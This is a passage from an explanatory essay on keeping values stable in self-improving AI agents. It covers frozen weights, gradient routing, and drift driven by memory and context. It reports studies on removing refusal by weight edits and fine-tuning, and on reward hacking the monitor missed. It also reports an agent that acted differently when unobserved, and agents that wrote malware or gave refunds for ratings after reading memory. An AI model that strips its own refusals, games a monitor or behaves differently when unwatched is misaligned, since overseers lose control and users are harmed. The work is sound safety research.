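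To test the idea, they taught the model false versions of 12 facts by two methods. The training data for the first method came from instructing a model to assert the falsehood, and for the second from describing a world in which it was true. Under the first method, misalignment was greatest for the facts whose true version the model still represented most strongly, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions. The second method left the model believing the falsehoods more, and produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This is good evidence that belief matters, though the two sets of data also differed in wording, and a model's beliefs are hard to vary on their own. How the account would cover insecure code, which contains no assertions, is also less clear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), from the same month, still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as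 contested.

A safety filter that caught most of the openly harmful training data flagged at most 2.2% of any set of false facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues add that a model cannot distinguish a true update from a false one if the update contradicts what it learned earlier. The values of a self-improving agent that trains on the news might therefore shift even if its training data contains nothing that anyone would think to exclude.

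### A narrow passage with many sources

A behaviour can be controlled at a single point in a network's activity without having a separate place in its weights. In a toy network, 100 units each detect some sign of a harmful request, such as the name of a poison, and each adds 0.02 to a total z. The network refuses if z exceeds 1. A harmful request that activates all 100 units gives z = 100 × 0.02 = 2. Reading z is enough to predict every refusal, and setting it to 0 prevents them all. But the network also uses these units to answer innocent questions about poisons. If training on a new task weakens each contribution to 0.009, z drops to 0.9 for the same request and the network stops refusing, even though the rule that compares z with 1 is unchanged.

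The refusal direction has the same shape. Arditi and colleagues could make its removal permanent by editing weights. For every matrix W that writes to the running list of numbers, the edit is

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

which deletes r from whatever W produces. The target is a single direction, but the edit changes matrices in every layer.

Nadaf found a similar asymmetry for emergent misalignment. Before any harmful training, Qwen2.5-14B already had a small group of directions that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one. Deleting them from the model's activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Applying the same deletion to the weight updates left the rate at about 27%, and three ways of editing the weights after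 training also failed to remove the disposition. These results come from one model, so the exact pattern may not hold in others.

A copying test gave more mixed results. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) worked with three misaligned versions of a small Qwen model. In each version, they chose five of the 576 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and replaced their output with that of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the version trained on risky financial advice, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the one trained on bad medical advice. Replacing random heads made much less difference. The percentages are rough because there were only nine test questions, but the number of misaligned answers that remained suggests that a good part of the misalignment depended on other parts of the model.

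Engineers should be cautious about freezing the layers where a value seems to be located, given an older finding about factual knowledge. Researchers can locate a fact in a network by garbling the input and then restoring the original activity one layer at a time, to see which layer brings the right answer back. As Lee and colleagues recount, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer this method identifies is not the best one to edit when changing the fact. Restoring activity shows where information passes through the current network, but the effect of an edit depends on how the output responds to changed weights, and several layers may be able to produce the same response. Freezing layers runs into the same difficulty, since training can still change the others. When Lee and colleagues froze the layers up to the depth where refusal had returned, training on 100 harmful examples still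 removed it.

### What refusal leaves out

Refusal is also a limited proxy for values. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code generally still refused explicit harmful requests, even though they gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing this broader malice. A core could therefore preserve refusal perfectly while the agent's other values changed radically.

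Many refusals have nothing to do with values, such as refusals of the vague and impossible requests that Joad and colleagues studied. A model can also avoid harm without refusing. When Lu and colleagues pushed models towards the assistant character, most of the improvement came from harmless answers. One model, prompted to play a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, suggested a boycott. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests for refusal phrases and for safety. The two scores differed for 9,653 replies, 92% of which contained no recognisable refusal but were rated safe.

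An agent's values also show when there is nothing to refuse, as when the shop's agent gave refunds that nobody had requested. Whether it cares more about ratings than about the shop's money shows over many ordinary exchanges, and some of that preference comes from its notes rather than its weights.

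## Freezing part of the weights while the rest keep learning

Suppose an engineer finds a weight that makes a network refuse harmful requests, freezes it, and lets training go on changing the others. A network with only two weights is enough to show what can go wrong. It computes a refusal score

s = 2x + wx

where x measures how harmful a request looks, and it refuses whenever s is above 0. The 2 is the frozen weight. The other weight, w, starts at 0 and can still change. A plainly harmful request has x = 1, so its score is 2 and the network refuses it.

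New training data give the same request a target score of −1. Because the first weight is frozen, training can reduce the squared error (s + 1)² only by lowering w, which settles at −3, where 2 + w = −1. A checksum would confirm that the frozen weight hasn't changed since the engineer set it. But the score is now 2x − 3x = −x, so the network complies, and the more harmful a request looks, the further its score falls below zero.

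Freezing does delay the switch from refusing to complying. If each training step moves a weight by a tenth of the slope of the error, the score drops below zero after five steps with one weight frozen. With both weights free, both contribute to the change, and the score drops below zero after three. After four steps, the partly frozen network would therefore still refuse, while the other would comply.

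A large model has billions of weights that might serve as w, but the weights that matter for refusal may still be hard to replace. Several groups have tested this by freezing part of a model and training the rest.

### Freezing the weights that refusal depends on

Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate subspace for safety, but Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found individual weights that refusal depends on. They studied Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful requests and to answering ordinary ones. Some weights ranked high for both. Removing the weights that ranked highest for refusal stopped the smaller model from refusing, but also cut its average accuracy on six language tests from 58% to about 35%. Wei and colleagues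 therefore took the weights that also ranked high for ordinary answers off the removal list, which left about 3% of the model's weights on it. With only those removed, the model refused almost nothing and its accuracy stayed above 50%.

They then froze the weights that ranked highest for refusal and fine-tuned the model on a few ordinary instructions from a public collection called Alpaca, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. These are the shares of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse afterwards:

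| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing made a real difference only with ten examples, and even then a model with two thirds of its weights frozen failed to refuse 23% of harmful requests.

The two results are compatible. Removing these weights shows that refusals depend on them, but the weights in a core must keep producing refusals however the other weights change, which is a harder condition to meet. In the two-weight network, setting the frozen weight to 0 would also end the refusals, but freezing it does not preserve them.

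Wei and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had built new pathways around the frozen weights. Poppi, Yong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024), using the multilingual models Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning either model on 100 harmful examples in one language made it give harmful answers in other languages too. To find the weights responsible, they ranked each weight by how far it had moved and how much that affected the answers. They took the top fifth for each of several languages and kept the weights that appeared in every list. Copying only these weights into the original Qwen model raised its rate of harmful answers in English from 0% to 31.7%.

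Next they froze the weights they had found, repeated the fine-tuning, and searched again. They found a different group, and copying it into the original model raised the rate to 30.5%. Results in Italian and Bengali were similarly close, but in Arabic the second group had a weaker effect (17.5%, compared with 23.8% for the first). Poppi and colleagues also report that the two groups share no weights, but this follows from the method, since a frozen weight does not change and so cannot rank high. The more informative result is that other weights could produce an effect of nearly the same size.

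### Freezing whole layers

Freezing scattered weights leaves other weights in every layer free to change, so a designer might do better to freeze entire layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. In four chat models, they measured how much each layer's activity differed between two ordinary questions, and between an ordinary question and a malicious one. The two differences were similar in the first few layers. A gap between them opened in a band of middle layers and then levelled off. To find the edges of the band, they slightly strengthened different ranges of layers and counted how many innocent questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, the model then refused. In Llama-3-8B the band covers seven of the 32 layers. They reported that fine-tuned models kept most of their refusals when only this band was frozen, but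 not when other layers were frozen instead.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and on data with a hidden trigger. Neither trains a model directly against refusing, as contrary examples do by pairing harmful requests with answers that comply. Lee and colleagues ran this harder test on six models from four families. In their copying experiment, they had found the depth in each model at which the original model's activity brought refusals back. They froze every layer from the bottom up to that depth, then trained the remaining layers on 100 contrary examples.

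Freezing more than half of a model might weaken training simply because fewer weights can change. As a control, Lee and colleagues therefore froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused, with ranges over three runs:

| Model | Layers frozen | Before training | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Upper layers frozen (control) |
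|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 1–4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 6–7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 2–7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Most of these runs trained an adapter, but changing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B directly gave the same result. Lee and colleagues also froze the bands that Li and colleagues published for their four models. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, and freezing an equally wide band higher up did about as well.

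Lee and colleagues repeated the copying experiment on the partly frozen models to see what had happened inside them. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31, copying the original model's activity at layer 15 was enough to restore refusals when nothing had been frozen. Freezing layers 0 to 5 did not move this recovery point, but freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to layer 27 or 28, and freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to 29 or 30. The recovery point had to be above the frozen layers, because the original and retrained models are identical there and copying changes nothing. But the set-up did not require it to be ten layers above them, as it was when layers 0 to 17 were frozen. In the other five models, it was between two and nine layers above the frozen ones.

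The size of the changes fits the two-weight example. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama, the total change in its weights fell to 55% of its value with nothing frozen, while the average change in each part that could still learn rose by 57%. In the two-weight network, w moves by 1.5 when both weights are free and by 3 when the other weight is frozen.

Freezing most of the weights can preserve a model's refusal of harmful requests in some cases. With everything frozen except the last layer, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90 to 96% of harmful requests and OLMo-2-7B refused 66 to 73%. The other four models Lee and colleagues tested this way refused 13% or fewer. An agent with this much frozen would also have little capacity left to learn.

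### Where freezing helps

Freezing was more useful than the refusal counts suggest. Lee and colleagues also had a safety classifier rate the answers, and in all six models it found fewer harmful ones when the lower layers were frozen. The difference was largest in OLMo-2-13B, where the harmful share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Many of the answers restated the request and then remarked that it was illegal or unkind, and these were not counted as refusals. Freezing the upper layers had almost no such effect, so the position of the frozen layers mattered.

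Freezing the lower layers also preserved refusals when there were few contrary examples. After five such examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91 to 96% of harmful requests with its lower layers frozen, 16 to 24% with the upper layers frozen instead, and at most 5% with nothing frozen. Llama's protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. With its lower layers frozen, OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all its refusals at 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept some. In Yi, freezing the upper layers protected refusals almost as well, so that result is weak evidence about where to freeze. In OLMo-2-13B, five or ten examples did not remove refusals even with nothing frozen.

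A developer who fine-tunes on ordinary data is more likely to meet contrary examples as a small contamination. Lee and colleagues imitated this with 100 examples, of which a fixed share was contrary and the rest were ordinary tasks:

| Contrary share | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Upper layers frozen (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
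| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The frozen Llama model learned the ordinary task nearly as well as the unfrozen one, so freezing is useful protection for a company whose data accidentally contain a few bad examples.

A self-improving agent is at greater risk because it keeps training. Suppose the shop's agent fine-tunes itself every night on a hundred exchanges, and in five of them a customer rewarded a refund that nobody had asked for. If its care with the shop's money responded to training as refusal does, one night might do little harm. After twenty nights, the agent would have trained on a hundred contrary examples. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results do not show whether the harm from small batches accumulates. It does in the two-weight network, because w starts each night at the value it reached the night before.

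The best recent evidence for freezing comes from a different choice of what to freeze. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that safety is spread over many weights partly because of how engineers write the weights down. The two-weight network illustrates the idea. An engineer can describe its weights, 2 and w, by their sum, a = 2 + w, and their difference, d = 2 − w. The refusal score is then ax. If the engineer freezes a and lets training change d, both original weights may change, but the score for any given x stays the same.

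For a real layer with weight matrix W, the procedure goes as follows. Kim and colleagues run the model on harmful requests with refusals and record the activity that reaches the layer. They find the directions along which this activity varies most, and collect them as the columns of a matrix U. Then they rewrite the layer as

W̃ = W U

Each entry of W̃ describes how strongly one output of the layer responds to one of these directions. The method freezes the 10% of entries that refusals are most sensitive to and fine-tunes the rest.

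In one comparison, they fine-tuned a version of Llama-2-7B that already had added safety training, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The rate was 54% with nothing frozen, 34% with 10% of the original weights frozen, and 18% with 50% frozen. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered it to 15%.

The change of coordinates helped less in the paper's own breakdown for the standard chat version of the same model. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the success rate was 20.8% with nothing frozen, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 6.9% with them frozen in the new coordinates. Mathematics accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates therefore gave most of the benefit. Fine-tuning had barely weakened refusals in Gemma-2-9B,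 where the full method reduced the success rate only from 5.4% to 5.0%.

Kim and colleagues trained on tasks such as mathematics and medical questions, which contain no contrary examples. This probably explains much of the gap between their results and those of Lee and colleagues. Training on mathematics problems does not reward a lower refusal score, so any loss of refusals is a side effect that can be blocked without hindering the training. When contrary examples reward a lower score, training will change whichever free weights can produce it. The ordinary instructions in Wei and colleagues' test may fall in between, since every example rewards doing as the user asks.

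### Deciding in advance where learning goes

All these methods search for a value after training has already put it wherever it happened to go. A designer could instead reserve a place for it from the start. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which examples can change which weights. In ordinary training, every example yields a gradient g for each weight, the slope that tells the training program which way to move it. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which depends on both the example and the part of the network:

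change in weight = −η · m · g

Here η is the size of the training step. With m = 1 the example changes the weight as usual, and with m = 0 it leaves the weight unchanged. The network still uses all its weights to process every example.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty for using more numbers than necessary. A second network, given only the half reserved for 5 to 9, could reconstruct those digits but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

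Most later experiments use the technique to remove something. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a language model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology. Their variant, selective gradient masking, works like this:

1. In each layer, reserve a few units for biology (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units).
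2. On articles labelled as biology, run the whole network but update only the reserved weights.
3. On a tenth of the other articles, set the reserved weights to zero while the network runs, so that the rest learns to work without them.
4. On all remaining articles, train everything as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

When general ability was held equal, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without those articles. Biology also appears in articles with other labels, and models trained without the labelled articles still learn from these. The reserved weights seem to take up this learning too, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved units can predict biology text, they reduce the error on unlabelled biology as well, and the remaining error gives the other units less training signal to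 learn it.

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. When 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. Removal was also fairly durable, since the Wikipedia model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, compared with 50 for a model in which a standard method had suppressed the knowledge after training. Shilov and colleagues' method took about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. All these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that leakage keeps shrinking in the largest ones.

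In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined reward hacking, which is closer to a value than knowledge of biology is. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by means its developers did not intend. In their main task, the model must combine some integers into an expression that equals a target number and return a small program that checks the answer. The model can cheat by returning a check that always passes, by deleting the rule that each integer may appear only once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The experimenters' monitor recognised only the first trick.

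Ward and colleagues attached two adapters to a frozen Qwen3-8B. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training updated only the second adapter. Other attempts updated both, and separate programming tasks where cheating was impossible updated only the first. With both adapters attached, the model came to use the always-passing check in up to 38% of its attempts. After they removed the second adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

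Two comparisons suggest that the routing reduced the cheating. A model trained without routing still cheated about 22% of the time after its adapter was removed. Penalising every flagged attempt taught the model to avoid the always-passing check, but it then deleted the rule about integers in about 26% of its attempts, and the monitor could not detect the deletions.

### Confining a value in order to keep it

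If training can confine a tendency to cheat to weights that a designer can delete, perhaps it can also confine honesty to weights that a designer can freeze. An experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes close to this. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, with a diamond in one square and a ghost in another. The designers want it to go to the diamond, but they can only sometimes observe which one it has reached, and the agent can detect when they can. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could observe it and to go to a nearby ghost when they couldn't.

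Cloud and colleagues then gave the agent two modules and a gate that mixed their outputs. Training updated only the first module after an observed visit to the diamond, and only the second after an observed visit to the ghost. Unobserved episodes updated the whole network. When the researchers used the first module alone, the agent headed for the diamond even where nobody could observe it, so training had placed the pursuit of diamonds in that module. With 5% of squares observed, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. The setting is very simple, though, and the method requires one module to still produce sensible behaviour without the other, which Cloud and colleagues acknowledge is not true in general.

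If the designers froze only the diamond module, the gate could still learn to give it no weight. To prevent this, they would have to freeze the gate as well, but then the agent could no longer learn when to rely on anything else.

The same problem would arise without a gate. Removing a behavior only requires that the rest of the network not already contain it, but keeping one also requires that the rest never learn to counteract the frozen part. Routing during the original training puts no limit on what later training can do. The two-weight network starts from perfect confinement, since all of its tendency to refuse is in the frozen weight and w is 0. Shilov and colleagues' model relearned biology in 350 steps, so the network around a confined region can learn what the region used to hold, and there is no obvious reason why the opposite would be harder to learn.

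Absorption draws related learning into the reserved region by updating that region's weights, so it can't help once the region is frozen. After that, new examples that bear on the value can only change the weights outside the region.

Labeling the training examples is also difficult. Wikipedia's own classifier can identify the articles on biology, which make up less than 4% of the text. Examples that teach an agent to care about the shop's money are much harder to identify, because nearly every exchange with a customer bears on it a little. The value also depends on knowledge of prices, parcels and people. The agent could no longer add to that knowledge if it were stored in the frozen weights, but if it were stored elsewhere, it would keep changing while the frozen weights relied on it.

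A direct experiment could overturn these arguments. It would route a model's safety training into a reserved region, freeze that region, train everything else on contrary examples, and compare the result with an ordinary model that has the same number of frozen weights. The experiments by Cloud, Shilov and Ward and their colleagues tested removal rather than freezing. A region that has specialised from the start may be harder to work around than one that researchers find afterwards, particularly if the rest of the network has learned to rely on it.

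Ward and colleagues' method could also be reversed. A designer could leave the value where it is, freeze the whole original model, and route all doubtful learning into a detachable adapter. In the shop, a monitor would flag exchanges in which a refund earned a five-star rating, and only the adapter would learn from them. As with any adapter, this makes it possible to return to the old model but doesn't safeguard the agent's conduct while the adapter is attached. It also works only to the extent that the monitor can tell which lessons are doubtful.

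Even if part of the weights withstood all further training, text in the context could still change the model's behavior. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could restore a model's missing biology knowledge by putting the facts in the context. The shop's agent also reads its notes about refunds from the context.

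## How conduct changes when the weights are fixed and the context is not

A designer can keep training from working around a frozen part of a network by freezing all of it. The agent can then improve only through its memory, instructions, tools and harness code. Many deployed agents already work like this. Their weights could be called a very large immutable core, but their behavior also depends on the text they read, which keeps changing.

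### A fixed function of a changing context

Adding time steps t to the earlier formula for conduct, F(H(s, m)), gives two rules:

action: a_t = F(H(s_t, m_t))

memory: m_{t+1} = U(m_t, a_t, r_t)

F is still the model's function, and H is still how the harness builds the context from the situation s and the memory m. The new symbols are r for the feedback and U for the routine that updates the memory. F never changes, but each action can alter the memory, which is part of F's next input.

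A context can even affect an output in exactly the way that a change of weights would. *Learning without training* (2025) gives the formula for a transformer block, the standard layer of a language model. Let x be the list of numbers that reaches a weight matrix W when the model reads a request on its own, and x + d the list when it has read some notes first. Then

W(x + d) = (W + ΔW) x, where ΔW = (W d) xᵀ / (x · x)

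Multiplying ΔW by x gives W d, which is what the notes contributed. (Real blocks need a further correction, because part of the signal bypasses the matrix.)

Suppose a layer with weights W = (2, −3) computes a refusal score from two numbers: how harmful the request looks, and how strongly the notes favour complying. Without notes, a harmful request gives x = (1, 0) and a score of 2, so the model refuses. With notes, the input is (1, 1) and the score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the model complies. The formula gives a weight change of ΔW = (−3, 0), so the notes have the same effect as lowering the first weight from 2 to −1. Fine-tuning the two-weight network also brought the score to −1.

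*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to more recent designs, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to any token and any block. Context still differs from training in two ways. First, ΔW depends on x and d, so it differs for each request and disappears when the notes are removed, whereas training makes one change that applies to everything the model reads afterwards. Second, although every context has the same effect as some weight change, some weight changes may have effects that no context can reproduce, so freezing the weights could still rule out some conduct that fine-tuning would produce.

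### An agent that read its own strategies

Shao and colleagues measured how far memory alone can shift an agent's conduct. They ran SE-Agent, a coding agent, on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B with its weights fixed. Over three rounds, the agent worked on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and wrote down strategies based on its attempts. Its success rate on those problems rose from 46% to 60%.

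They then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. In the test without memory, the prompt told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant. In the test with memory, the prompt added the strategies and memories from the earlier work, with advice to learn from them. Another model judged the replies:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
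| Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

With memory, refusals fell from 159 to 87, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 replies were neither, presumably because the code was too incomplete or faulty to count as a successful attack. The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, so they probably contained no advice about malware.

It is less clear what about the added text had this effect. The prompt with memory was longer, described earlier successes, and encouraged the model to use them to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues did not test an equally long text about something else. This might not matter to a designer, since a working agent's memory would add the length and encouragement along with the strategies.

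The shop agent's refund story also comes from their experiments. In a simulation of 100 customer exchanges, the agent's answers to ten test questions stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it.

In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past actions and ratings by hand, and gave each to seven models along with a new question. One customer-service agent issued a refund when asked about the exchange policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a medical assistant, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot, after a history in which reassuring answers had rated well. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to go to the emergency room, reasoning that the low ratings for this advice probably came from milder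 cases. Without these histories, none of the models gave unsafe answers. However, the customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so the agents that pursued high ratings were partly following instructions.

Conduct can also change when the weights and the memory both stay the same, if the harness calls the model differently. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for a better workflow for Qwen2.5-72B on coding tasks. In the workflow it selected, the model wrote three independent solutions and then chose among them. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The model tended to choose detailed answers, which are often more harmful when the request is harmful.

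A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If each attempt has a 0.363 probability of ending in a refusal, independently of the others, and the choosing step always picks an answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts end in refusals. That has a probability of 0.363³, or about 5%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match with 5.6% may be luck. Even so, an agent can clearly refuse much less often than the model inside it.

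Saved tools can cause similar trouble. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

Freezing the weights completely prevents the loss of safety that further training can cause. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues found that this training reduced the share of the malicious requests that a 7-billion-weight model refused from 31.3% to 0.6%, although they found nothing explicitly harmful in the training problems. Over 200 steps of such training, safety declined gradually, without the sudden drop they saw in the customer-service agent.

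### Later measurements

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ratings on 11 models available in January 2026. They also tried a prompt-based safety reminder. The table shows the share of unsafe answers without memory, with memory, and with both memory and the reminder. Each figure comes from about ten cases, so a 10-point difference is a single answer.

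| Model | Customer service | Medicine | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 → 100 → 100% | 0 → 50 → 30% | 40 → 100 → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 → 100 → 70% | 0 → 100 → 80% | 50 → 90 → 0% |
| Grok 4 | 0 → 100 → 100% | 0 → 70 → 80% | 40 → 70 → 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 0 → 90 → 80% | 0 → 50 → 60% | 60 → 80 → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 → 0% | 0 → 0 → 0% | 0 → 0 → 0% |

Ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in at least 90% of the customer-service cases once they had a memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field, including finance. So how much a memory can change a model's conduct depends heavily on the model's weights. But after Claude wrote a tool for a harmless task, it reused the tool unsafely in 40% of similar but more sensitive tasks.

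In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or a concern about costs, and then a professional task where that trait was irrelevant. The models chose worse settings for their tools in 38 to 83% of cases, compared with 5 to 12% when the memories were neutral. This is good evidence that a memory's content matters, not just its presence. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios to bring out the failure.

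*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies eight memory designs and finds that violations increase as memory accumulates. Its test separates the effect of growing memory from changes in the tasks, because an agent might also do worse over time if its tasks get harder.

A changing context can also make an agent safer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, keeps an agent's core instructions in a file called SOUL, which the agent may edit. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave four models a SOUL file that one agent had rewritten there, and exposed each model to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Fewer attacks succeeded against each of the four, with the number falling from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B and from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B. The agents' reading may explain the drop, since 34 of the 100 most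 popular posts on Moltbook were about safety.

### Restoring the old self-description

If an agent's instructions have changed for the worse, an operator might restore the old ones. Tallam tested whether this restores the old conduct. The experiment belongs to a framework that divides an agent into five layers:

1. Pretraining, which produces the basic weights.
2. Post-training alignment, which adjusts the weights to shape defaults such as refusal.
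3. Self-narrative, the text that describes the agent's character and role.
4. Memory.
5. Weight-level adaptation, meaning changes to the weights that result from the agent's own activity.

Freezing all the weights fixes layers 1 and 2 and rules out layer 5. The self-narrative and the memory can still change. People can easily compare two versions of a self-narrative and undo an edit. They can also read the notes in memory, but they can't easily tell how much each one will influence later decisions.

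Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini a self-description that called for careful answers and openness about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. With the new description in place, the agent had repeated exchanges with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and stored some of them in its memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. A second model scored the answers to five tasks, such as whether to approve a contract or install an urgent software fix:

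| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit and the memory together had raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0. After the agent's original description was restored, the score fell only to 5.4, so 3.4 of the 5.0 points, or about two thirds of the shift, remained. The agent's answers no longer matched its original description well.

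Five tasks, one model and one judge provide very little evidence, and Tallam calls the result preliminary. A larger pilot tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and measured, without a judge, how far the answers had moved from the originals. By a measure based on meaning, the answers after the restoration were still nearly 80% as far from the originals as they had been before it. But this memory consisted of 50 general technical questions and answers, and any added text might have moved the wording that far. Changing only the description, with no memory, had moved the answers about as far. Tallam accepts that the pilot cannot separate a lasting influence of memory from a general sensitivity to context.

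If an agent's weights are frozen, its operator can fix the problem more thoroughly by clearing the memory as well as restoring the description. The model then receives exactly the same input as on the first day, so its conduct returns to what it was, apart from randomness. Resetting the text this way would not undo a change in the weights. The agent also loses everything it has learned, unless the operator can tell which notes did the damage and delete only those.

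### What trained-in and prompted values share

A model might use the same internal machinery for values it learned in training and values given in its instructions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for both in the activity of several open models. They used ten values from a psychological theory, including benevolence, power and security. For each value, they collected answers to ordinary questions, both with no instructions about values and with an instruction to prioritise that value. In each condition, they found a direction for the value by comparing answers that expressed it with answers that did not, the same method used for refusal.

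The trained-in and prompted directions for the same value overlapped only partly. Adding either one to a model's activations made it express the value more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the trained-in direction raised scores on a six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.74, and the prompted direction by 2.21. With the overlap removed, the gains fell to 0.47 and 1.62, which suggests that prompting relies more on mechanisms the two don't share. But in free-form answers, scored out of ten, removing the overlap cut the effect of both directions by about half, so the size of the separate part depends on the measure used.

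Han and colleagues subtracted the trained-in direction from the prompted one for each of ten values, and found that the differences all pointed in a similar direction. Adding the average difference made the models follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate of prompts that encouraged the model to help with harmful requests from 13.3% to 97.2% on one standard set.

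A written value therefore seems to act partly through meanings the model learned in training and partly through the model's general readiness to follow its prompt. That readiness extends to bad instructions as well as to a constitution. It may also extend to notes in a memory, which would then compete with the constitution, though Han and colleagues did not test memories.

### Was the disposition there from the start?

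A defender of frozen weights can reply that none of these agents changed its values. On this view, Qwen3-Coder was disposed from the first day to write malware after reading a long list of strategies, and Shao and colleagues only supplied the list. A model's values would then be the whole of F, including what the model does in contexts nobody has tried yet.

When the weights are fixed, the mapping F from context to conduct does not change. This helps a designer because a test of how the model responds to a certain context stays valid for as long as the weights do, whereas changing weights would require repeating the test. When the context changes, constant values should sometimes lead to different conduct. An agent that learns about a customer's nut allergy should stop recommending the almond cake, and it would be odd to call this a change in how much it cares about the customer.

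But the contexts in which F behaves badly may be impossible to find in advance. If each of 50 notes may or may not be in the memory, a single request has 2⁵⁰ possible contexts, or about 10¹⁵. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 35,000 years.

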